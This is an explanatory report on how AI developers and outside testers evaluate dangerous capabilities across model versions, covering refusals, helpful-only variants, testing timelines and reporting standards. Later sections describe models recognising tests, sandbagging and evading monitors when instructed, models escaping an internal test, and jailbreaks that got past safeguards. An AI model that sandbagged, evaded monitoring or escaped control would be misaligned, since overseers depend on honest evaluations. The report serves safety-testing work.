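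Cost is a more serious objection. Testing takes skilled staff and chips that could otherwise be training the model, and pausing a run while the tests finish costs more still. OpenAI says that its new security requirements for research brought "great cost and delays", and it estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. That figure is for continuous monitoring rather than periodic tests, but it gives an idea of the overhead a large developer has been willing to accept. Most tests can run alongside training, and developers can reserve the expensive ones for checkpoints that cheap indicators suggest have changed.

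A developer can also run fewer tests by assuming that a new model has already reached a given risk level. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg report, said that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, the level below Critical in its framework. A developer that applies the safeguards for that level from the start has less need to find out exactly when a model reaches it, and its testers can concentrate on the next level. The drawback is that some models get safeguards they didn't need.

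This does not help with competition, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI has argued for common rules partly for this reason, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of one of its posts. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

Early scores can also mislead. A low score describes one checkpoint and goes out of date as soon as training resumes, so applying it to the finished model takes further argument. A high score is useful immediately, even if the final model scores lower, because the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Zhang and colleagues note that the latest checkpoint in a run is not always the best, and describe a method that stops a run after several declines in its scores and keeps an earlier copy.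 The most dangerous checkpoint of M might therefore come from the middle of the run, and no release test would examine it.

A simpler reason good results can mislead is that nobody thought to test for the right thing. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access because the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. The company used these failures to build new evaluations, according to its retrospective, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Limited, closely watched use can reveal what tests miss, but only once the model is already in use.

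## Testing a helpful-only version

A helpful-only version of a model follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse them. Evaluators use it to measure what the model can do when it attempts a task. It answers questions more reliably than a base model and, unlike a release candidate, doesn't refuse them. A low score from this version is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the skill than a low score from either of the others.

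### How it differs from a jailbroken or unfiltered model

Developers block harmful requests in more than one way. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse them, runs separate programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and looks for signs of abuse afterwards. Testers who switch off the classifiers still face a model that has learned to refuse.

| Version | Follows instructions | Has learned to refuse | Filters |
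|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Poorly | No | None |
| Helpful-only version | Yes | No | None |
| Release candidate with filters off | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Jailbroken deployed system | Yes | Yes, but a trick gets round it | On, but a trick gets round them |

SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risks, calls a helpful-only version "railfree". Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* defines a railfree model as one that has its system-level guardrails disabled and shows no learned refusals.

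A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the result depends on how good the trick is. If testers jailbreak M and get a vague protocol, they can't tell whether M can't produce a better one or the jailbreak only partly worked. Some tricks also make the answer worse, for instance by making M write the protocol as dialogue for a play.

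Products for vetted customers are not helpful-only versions either. Claude Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards for some work in biology and cybersecurity, but Anthropic reports that it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

### Two ways to make one

If a developer trains a model in stages and leaves safety training until last, it can save a checkpoint just before that stage with almost no extra work. If other training follows safety training, the checkpoint will lack that too. For example, if M's safety training is followed by another round of reinforcement learning on code, the saved copy will probably be worse at programming than the release candidate.

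Many developers don't train in such neat stages. The same round of training may reward M for correct maths, clear writing and refusing to help with weapons. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that this kind of training may never produce a "pre-mitigation" model to save, in which case the developer has to build a helpful-only version for the tests.

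It could do this by repeating the post-training without the refusal training. That should give the closest match to the released model, but reinforcement learning on a large model is expensive, and few developers would want to pay for it twice. The cheaper way is to fine-tune a copy of the finished model on requests paired with compliant answers. But careless fine-tuning can damage other abilities, and examples that contain real instructions for growing a pathogen could give M information that the released version lacks.

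Bowen and colleagues tried the cheaper method, fine-tuning, on Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models. The fine-tuned models refused much less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. This is encouraging, but multiple-choice questions are a weak test of whether a model has kept its abilities.

A version may still refuse requests even if its label suggests otherwise. The same researchers surveyed companies' safety reports and found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, so readers could not tell how often these versions refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but the models still declined some requests. A developer that reports a helpful-only score should therefore also report how often that version refused.

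### What refusals do to a score

Suppose M can answer 70% of the questions on a virology test, and the developer has set an alarm at 60%. M refuses half the questions at random, and the testers count each refusal as a wrong answer. If a is M's accuracy on the questions it answers and r is the share it refuses, then:

score = a × (1 − r) = 0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

M appears to be far below the alarm level when it is really above it. Relatively few refusals can cause this error. With a true accuracy of 70%, refusing just over 14% of the questions brings the score under 60%.

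One fix is to leave out the refused questions, which gives what SecureBio calls a refusal-corrected score. For M this score is 70%, which is correct, but only because the refusals were random. Real models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous. Suppose M would get 90% of the refused questions right and 50% of the others. Its true accuracy is still 70%, but its corrected score is 50%, too low to trigger the alarm. If the two figures were reversed, the corrected score would be 90%.

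Unless the testers assume something about the refused questions, they can say only that the true accuracy lies between a(1 − r), if M would have got them all wrong, and a(1 − r) + r, if it would have got them all right. The width of this range equals the refusal rate, r. If M refuses half the questions and answers 70% of the rest correctly, the range is 35% to 85%.

For some real models, the range is too wide to be useful. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on practical questions about especially worrying human pathogens. The checkpoint scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. The only models with higher corrected scores were GPT-5.4, which had refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which had refused more than 90%. The Opus 4 score is therefore based on fewer than one question in ten, and nobody can tell from it whether Opus 4 knew more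 about these pathogens than GPT-5.5 did.

Refusals are also harder to count than this arithmetic suggests, because a model can refuse and still help. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task about getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, but in those attempts it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On another task, which asked for a plan of a whole protein-design project, every run contained a statement of refusal, but many then offered an "alternative" that met much of the original request. Scoring these runs as zero hides the help the model gave, and so does excluding them, as SecureBio did in its corrected scores for that set of tasks.

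A developer may also pass refused requests to a different model, which makes the score even harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this happened to outside evaluators who ran Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark of long tasks. Fable refused about 35% of them, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log but not in the response. The evaluators published comparisons both for tasks that Fable had done alone and for a composite of the two models.

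Refusals affect long tasks most, because one refusal can end the attempt. If M refuses only 5% of steps, it will get through a 20-step task without refusing about 36% of the time. Even patient questioning by experts doesn't solve the problem. Three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints, and two of them found it hard to establish how much the models knew about their own fields of virology because the models refused so often. With a helpful-only version, they would not have had to guess how much the models knew.

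### The 2025 argument for reporting two results

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI want companies to test a model both with and without its safeguards, and to report both results, because safeguards fail. Users find new jailbreaks, and customers who fine-tune a model through a company's API can train away its refusals. An insider or a thief may get hold of the model's weights, or the company may publish them.

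If people can get around a model's safeguards, somebody needs to know how dangerous the model is without them. A pre-mitigation test estimates how much harm a person could do with unrestricted access. The estimate is rough because testers can never elicit a model's abilities perfectly.

A post-mitigation test measures something else, namely how much harm a person could do with the restricted product. This result is a lower bound, since someone may discover a better jailbreak next month. Neither result can be worked out from the other. Bowen and colleagues therefore consider the results together, and suggest a different course for each combination:

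| | Refuses consistently | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, even of the weights | Release may still be safe, but the refusals need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found** | A restricted service may be safe if the company guards the weights and has very reliable safeguards before it allows fine-tuning | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

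Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a single good result should be enough. On this view, a developer that shows a model cannot do anything dangerous has made its case for release, whether or not the model refuses. They reply that tests should also inform planning, and that measuring refusals on a harmless model shows whether the safeguards are ready for a dangerous one.

The critic seems right about the release decision. If M can't help with a weapon even when it complies, its refusal rate is irrelevant to whether it is safe to release. The planning benefit is real but smaller, because the next model may come from a different training recipe and refuse quite differently. The argument for adding a helpful-only test to a refusal test is much stronger. A good refusal rate doesn't measure how bad things will get if the refusals fail, so a developer that relies on refusals has good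 reason to run the helpful-only test as well.

At the time, few companies reported results for both a low-refusal version and a version with mitigations. OpenAI's report on its o1 model covered both. Anthropic gave results only for low-refusal versions, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with mitigations. Meta's public statement on chemical and biological weapons for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence that did not specify the version. Outside evaluators could mostly test only the released models.

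### A case study of four models from 2024

To show how the two results could guide a decision, Bowen and colleagues tested four of the best models at the time: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now long out of date, and the study is mainly of interest for its method.

The researchers had no access to helpful-only versions of these models, so they looked for questions the released versions would answer. They used the roughly 400 chemistry questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. These questions are close enough to dangerous topics to be informative but mild enough that the models almost never refused them.

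To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that someone making a chemical weapon might type. They kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe and put them to all four models. An automatic grader then judged whether each model complied with each request.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
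| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

They then set thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, so OpenAI would have needed stronger safeguards before any release. o1 exceeded only the accuracy threshold, which made it suitable for a restricted service with well-guarded weights. Claude and Gemini were below both thresholds and might have been safe even with their weights published. If the accuracy threshold were raised to 80%, all four models' accuracy would have been acceptably low, and GPT-4o's compliance would have been a warning about future models.

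*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025), a later summary, notes that the thresholds are arbitrary and not based on a risk assessment. The study also used only 39 requests, so 15% is about six requests and 20% about eight, and a couple of answers separate a pass from a fail. GPT-4o also had to respond to requests it had written itself, which may have affected its compliance rate.

A more basic problem with the conclusion about publishing weights is that Bowen and colleagues describe the multiple-choice scores as a lower bound on what each model could do without safeguards. A score of 70% can therefore show that o1 is above a 60% line, but Claude could score 55% and still be capable of more than 60%. To show that a model is below the line, testers need a version that answers as well as it can, and they need to make a serious effort to elicit its capabilities.

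### Helpful-only results in 2026

Some outside testers now get the access that Bowen and colleagues lacked. SecureBio tested a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June 2026, on designing genetic sequences that DNA suppliers' screening would miss. The release candidate refused the task outright, but the railfree version of the same checkpoint evaded a commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts, a new record. The method it used was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, but testing only the release candidate would not have shown that the model could find it.

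The comparison is even clearer for OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards. On a harder version of the screening task, they refused at very different rates:

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Filters off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated variant | 100% |
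| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Only the railfree variant can show whether the model has become better or worse at the task. It scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. With production safeguards on, both models would have refused every request, so comparing them could not have distinguished a small decline from a dangerous jump.

Safeguards made much less difference on questions that the models were willing to answer. After correction for refusals, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62% on SecureBio's test of practical virology, far above the experts' 21.6%. This suggests that changing the safeguards has little effect on what the model knows. If so, testers can use the release candidate for ordinary knowledge tests and save the helpful-only version for tasks that a safeguarded model refuses.

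Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in its tests of online influence campaigns as well as in biology, but readers cannot always tell which version a reported result describes. Mowshowitz quotes biology results from Anthropic's test report on Mythos 5.2, in which teams of experts worked on hard scientific problems with the model's help. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The quoted results identify the model only as "Claude Mythos 5.2", the name of a product whose safeguards are relaxed but not removed. The teams also had trouble with the product's interface and tools, so their results may understate what the model could do in a better setting.

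### Keeping and sharing a model that never refuses

Keeping a helpful-only version is dangerous. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that retaining one for research gives thieves another target, and that building one outside the normal training process can create new security risks. They recommend strong security and restricted access. This advice is reasonable but brief, and the risk depends on who obtains the model.

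Someone who steals the release candidate can fine-tune away its refusals, as people already do with downloaded models, so a helpful-only copy would mainly save the thief some work. The developer has one more set of files to guard, but if it already protects the release candidate well enough for what the model can do, storing the helpful-only version under the same protection adds fairly little risk.

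The risk of misuse by someone with legitimate access increases more. An employee who wants help with a pathogen can get it from the helpful-only version without having to get past the deployed system's learned refusals and filters. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting access to a few named people, recording every request and having someone else review the records. When the model works as an agent, isolating it from outside systems matters even more than usual, because it hasn't been trained to avoid attacking them if a task calls for it.

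Outside testers rarely need the weights, because they can query a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can end their access when the work is done. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later. After testing, the developer could delete the helpful-only weights and keep only the instructions for rebuilding them. That reduces the risk of theft but makes it slow and expensive to check a disputed result, so keeping an encrypted copy for a fixed period may be a better compromise. Giving government testers access raises the same problems.

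### Weaker or stronger than the released model

Testing a helpful-only version could also give misleading results, because it differs from the released model in more than its refusals. A copy saved before safety training may lack capabilities the model gained later, and careless fine-tuning can make a specially built version less capable. In both cases, a reassuringly low score may underestimate what the released model can do.

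Testing a helpful-only version can also overstate what the released model can do. Safety training sometimes makes a model worse at harmless tasks too, and some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge as well as teach refusals. If the removal works, a copy saved beforehand will contain knowledge that the released model lacks. A high score for that copy would then exaggerate what a jailbreaker could get from the released model, though it would still be accurate for anyone who stole the copy.

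Testers can check for such differences by giving both versions harmless questions that neither will refuse. Bowen and colleagues' definition of a pre-mitigation model requires it to be about as capable as the post-mitigation model, or more capable, on uncontroversial subjects. If the helpful-only version does worse than the other version on ordinary biology, testers have little reason to trust its low score on dangerous biology.

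The number of questions limits how small a gap the check can detect. Suppose each version answers a separate set of 400 questions and gets about 60% right. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone, so testers could reliably detect only a gap of seven points or more. They can detect smaller gaps by giving both versions the same questions, several times each. Even if the versions score the same on harmless questions, they may differ on dangerous ones, particularly when the developer has tried to remove specific knowledge.

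### Risk when the safeguards are working

Critics can fairly say that a helpful-only score overstates the risk from an ordinary customer. A newspaper would be wrong to report GPT-6.2 Astra's 69.8% score as what "ChatGPT can do for terrorists", because the production safeguards blocked all of those requests.

Developers mostly use the helpful-only version's score to decide how strong the safeguards must be and how tightly to guard the weights, so they need to know what happens if the safeguards fail. The score also matters because, as SecureBio notes, developers may disable filters for trusted users. A determined attacker may have better tools or more time than the testers had, so the score is not a true worst case.

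A helpful-only test also cannot show whether the safeguards work. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored the same whether the model with filters off refused 2.1% of the screening requests or all of them. SecureBio discovered the low refusal rate only because it also tested that intermediate version. It reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied the updated variant a week later. The production filters had blocked every request throughout, so a test of the full production system would have missed the weakness too.

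A helpful-only version is also not much use for studying what a model might do on its own initiative. Bowen and colleagues say that their proposal addresses misuse by people, not models that pursue their own goals. Training that removes refusals can also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. To find out whether the released M would deceive its users or sabotage a task, developers have to test M with its safety training in place.

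## Testing the version that will be released

After safety training, testers can evaluate either the release candidate alone or the deployed system, which adds filters, monitoring, tools, a system prompt and account rules. The results can differ greatly even though the weights are the same.

### One set of weights, several systems

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the same underlying model, but Pro spends more computation on each question by working along several lines in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for both on a multiple-choice test of the hands-on knowledge involved in creating a biological threat. Experts score 80% on this test, GPT-5.5 scored below that, and Pro scored 81.67%. If the threshold for concern were the experts' score, the extra computation alone would have pushed the model past it. On general biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 32% and Pro scored 39%.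 The extra computation does not always help, and both versions scored below 1% on a hard protein-binding task. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence about Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computation could matter.

The harness, the program that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long task, can matter even more. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own harness, but less than an hour with the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, on a roughly comparable set of tasks. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. Testers who used only the product would have badly underestimated what a customer with a better harness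 could do.

Harnesses seem to matter less for questions that test knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on SecureBio's test of rare biological expertise both with and without the Codex harness.

The same weights can also produce different behaviour for different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent carries different risks from a chat window, so testing one is not enough to establish the risks of the other.

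### What only this test can show

Customers use the deployed system, so testing it gives the most direct evidence of what an ordinary user can get from the model. It is also the only way to find out whether the safeguards work together.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had experts try to get past its biological safeguards. With sustained effort, they got the model to give answers it should have refused. A separate classifier caught the serious cases, and the final launch configuration blocked all the ones that OpenAI had verified. If the experts had tested only the release candidate, they would have seen the model's failures without knowing that the classifier made up for them. They might also have missed how much depended on the classifier if they had tested only the deployed system.

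The cybersecurity safeguards did worse at first. After six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem. Other outside teams tested the final configuration, and it blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had confirmed. This is good evidence that the safeguards block known jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that they would block new ones.

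SecureBio measures refusals with BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that experts have sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before release, OpenAI had switched the filters off, so SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how well the product would refuse. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after the limited release in June 2026, and Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models. This was a useful warning, but trusted organisations already had the model.

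A test of the deployed system doesn't cover use inside the company. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which models escaped from an internal test. If so, a test of the product could have given a reassuring and correct result that didn't apply to the versions that caused the incident.

### What a low score leaves open

Suppose M, as deployed, completes only 5 of 100 cyberattack-planning tasks. Several explanations fit this result, and testers need different checks to tell them apart.

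| Possible explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|
| M lacks the ability | See whether a helpful-only version also fails after serious elicitation |
| M refuses | Count the refusals and compare with a helpful-only version |
| A filter blocks the answer | Repeat the test with filters off |
| The test is faulty | Read the failed attempts |
| M recognises the test and behaves differently | Look for signs of this in its reasoning, and use tasks taken from real work |
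| M underperforms on purpose | Compare its results with earlier models and with related tests |

Faults in test setups are common enough to check for every time. METR read through failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which needed tools the model didn't have. Leaving out those tasks raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. OpenAI set up a test of health advice wrongly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after release.

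The last two explanations in the table are the hardest to rule out, because much of the evidence comes from the model itself.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It doesn't necessarily lower a capability score, because a model can recognise a test without sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, because a model may follow rules more carefully when it expects someone to check.

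METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably recognise METR's tasks quite easily. To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning. It read 30 itself and ran an automated monitor on the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, all of them false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

If the model had openly planned to underperform in 5% of its runs, and the monitor had again caught 79% of such cases, the chance of catching at least one case in 51 transcripts would be 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.79)^51, or about 87%. Sandbagging would have to be more common than that to distort a score much, so the monitor would probably have caught any that did. But the calculation assumes that the model writes down what it is doing, and METR called its own evidence weak.

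Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a different problem with GPT-5.5. One of its tests gives the model an incentive to score below 50%. A representative checkpoint of the final model scored 99.6%, but in 52% of these attempts its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that this might be a test of its alignment, and it sometimes named the kind of test. Its reasoning never showed this level of awareness when the incentive was absent. The model may have scored well because it was honest or because it had worked out which answer the testers hoped to see.

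Awareness of being tested also seems to be rising. In Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed it, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for a pre-release GPT-5.3 Codex. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure may not be directly comparable with the others, because the amount of reasoning can affect how often a model mentions a test.

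The most worrying result so far is from September 2026, when OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so the result isn't evidence that it would do so unprompted. Still, it makes transcripts with no sign of sandbagging less reassuring than they were for METR a year earlier.

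Testers can get better evidence by comparing several sources. METR relied partly on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result being consistent with the trend from earlier models, scores on other benchmarks and OpenAI's expectations. A model would have to underperform consistently across all of these to mislead everyone. This reasoning works well for a small step beyond the previous model, but less well when the developer expects a large jump, because testers then have no reliable trend for comparison.

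### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers often get a model only days before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the disclosed cases up to April 2026, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table combines some of these cases with dates from METR, OpenAI and SecureBio.

| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model | Release |
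|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | From July 10, 2025, with three weeks of testing | August 7, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | From September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | September 29, 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks, from November 4, 2025 | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days, from November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 |
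| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | February 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre | A one-week window | February 5, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9, 2026 | April 23, 2026 |

Many companies don't disclose the dates, so these cases may not be typical. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, suggests that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. The closest case in the table is GPT-5, which METR tested for three weeks.

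Testers had even less time with the right version than these periods suggest. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and another on November 7. It learned on November 11 that the second was the final one. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run the tests again. METR collected its main results after this notice. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on November 14, so it had about two days to produce the main results in that report.

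SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over one week and ran its knowledge tests only on the later one. The released model differed slightly from both.

A week is enough time to run existing benchmarks, but not to design new experiments when a model behaves unexpectedly. SecureBio repeated each of its knowledge tests at least ten times on the GPT-5.5 checkpoint and still had time for long conversations with it. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time.

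### A release calendar

Longer access would help, but developers also have to choose when to give a model to testers. A later version is closer to what the public will use, but testing it leaves less time to act on the results.

Suppose M's developer plans to launch on day 28. Training ends on day 18, and the filters are ready on day 24. Outside tests take 7 days. If the tests reveal a problem, the developer needs 10 days to retrain M's refusals or 3 days to adjust a filter.

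| Version tested | Handed over | Results | Time left before launch | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Day 0 | Day 7 | 21 days | Retrain M and repeat the tests |
| Near-final checkpoint | Day 12 | Day 19 | 9 days | Adjust a filter, but not repeat the full tests |
| Final weights, filters off | Day 18 | Day 25 | 3 days | Adjust a filter, but not test it |
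| Deployed system | Day 24 | Day 31 | None | Fix the problem after launch |

The early test leaves three weeks for repairs, but M then trains for another 18 days and may gain abilities that nobody has tested. The test of the deployed system most closely reflects what people use, but its results arrive three days after launch. Any repair also creates a new version, as happened with GPT-5.5. UK AISI found the jailbreak in time for OpenAI to respond but could not verify the response.

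The obvious remedy is to delay the launch. A two-week delay would leave 11 days after the results for the deployed system arrive, enough to adjust a filter and run the full tests again. Commercial pressure makes delays unpopular, but if the launch date is fixed, the most realistic test can't affect the decision to launch.

Testers can also share results before they write their final report. According to miclchen, METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the model's release.

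A staged release is another partial solution. The developer gives the complete system to a small group of trusted customers, and testers examine it before everyone else gets access. This limits misuse by the public while the tests run. It doesn't reduce the risk of theft or internal accidents, and it only helps if the developer is willing to hold back the wider release when the results are bad.

### Which version produced each score

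Readers of a company's test report need to know whether a score came from the released model, an earlier checkpoint or a version with fewer safeguards. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, the report should at least identify the versions tested, state whether any was identical to the deployed one, and list the safeguards that were active. If the company tested only an earlier or alternative version, full marks also require an estimate of how that version's capabilities differ from the deployed model's. The estimate can be a short description in words, since there is no established method for measuring the difference.

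Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. At least one of the three fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers compared, and none met the other seven. Results for individual tests were weaker:

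| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

No report fully described its elicitation methods. A reader could know exactly which version a company had tested without knowing how hard the testers had tried to bring out its abilities.

The format of a test can hide differences between models too. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling.

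The study covers only three reports, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. A wider comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, covered eight companies' flagship models in late 2025. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final rounds of safety tests on the version they released, but listed no such statement for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Even when the developer tests the final version, outsiders may not. UK AISI, for example, had only an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

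The GPT-5.5 card is more open than many, but it still leaves gaps. OpenAI discloses that SecureBio's checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed model, which barely counts as an estimate of the difference. CAISI's cybersecurity findings came from a mix of versions, because its experts used the launch version and switched to one with reduced refusals when the launch version declined to help.

When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it uses scores from the older models' latest versions, which may differ from the versions it originally released. A column headed "GPT-5.4" in the GPT-5.5 card may therefore show scores for a different version from the one OpenAI tested before launching GPT-5.4.

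## When a test of one version supports a claim about another

Testers rarely have the final model for long, so claims about a released model's dangerous capabilities often depend on tests of some other version. Call the tested version A, and the version that the developer wants to use or release B. The argument from one to the other runs as follows:

1. A scored below the alarm level.
2. B is more capable than A by at most a certain amount.
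3. Therefore B is below the capability threshold.

A checkpoint score below the alarm level shows that the finished model will score below the threshold only if the gap between the two levels is at least as large as the most the model is predicted to gain. Suppose a developer sets both levels at 60% on some test. M's checkpoint from week 16 of a 20-week run scores 55%, and the developer correctly predicts that M will gain at most 10 points by week 20. M could still finish at 65%, above the threshold.

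### What the premises require

The conclusion is about an ability, but the first premise is only about A's score, which refusals, faulty tasks or a poor harness can push below what A can do. The score is also an estimate from a limited number of tasks, so a careful developer would compare the top of its margin of error with the alarm level.

The second premise needs some reason to believe that the difference is limited. The best evidence is usually a list of what the developer changed between A and B. As a rough guide:

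| Change between A and B | How well A's capability score carries over |
|---|---|
| Filters and account rules | Fully, because the weights are the same |
| Refusal training | Well, if A answered the questions and both versions do equally well on harmless ones |
| Better formatting and instruction following | Well for recalled knowledge, poorly for long tasks with tools |
| Weeks of further reinforcement learning | Poorly, unless the developer has measured the gains in similar runs |
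| A new base model | Only as a forecast |

Developers sometimes point out that A and B share a base model. This is weak evidence that they have similar capabilities, since R1-Zero's maths scores rose steeply while its base model stayed the same.

The argument is much weaker for safeguards. Capability tends to grow over a training run, so a developer can at least estimate further gains, but a refusal rate can rise or fall sharply after a small change, as happened when OpenAI updated one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers therefore need to test refusals and filters on the version that people will use.

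### The arithmetic of a safety buffer

Let S be the tested score, G the largest growth the developer expects before the next test, E the elicitation shortfall (how much more a better effort could have got out of the tested version), and T the capability threshold. The developer can rely on the earlier test if:

S + G + E < T

The safety buffer is G + E, and the alarm level is T − (G + E). The condition covers growth the developer can foresee, but not changes other people make after release.

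METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) is a convenient scale for an example because METR tracks how fast it grows. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, which is about 1.3 in six weeks and 3.2 in six months.

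On this scale, growth and elicitation multiply the score instead of adding to it, so the condition becomes S × g × e < T, where g is the growth factor and e is the elicitation factor. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum. Suppose M's developer sets a threshold of 40 hours, M scores 10 hours, and a better harness might double M's score.

| | Next test in six weeks | Next test in six months |
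|---|---|---|
| Growth factor, g | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Elicitation factor, e | 2 | 2 |
| M's highest expected horizon before the next test | 26 hours | 63 hours |
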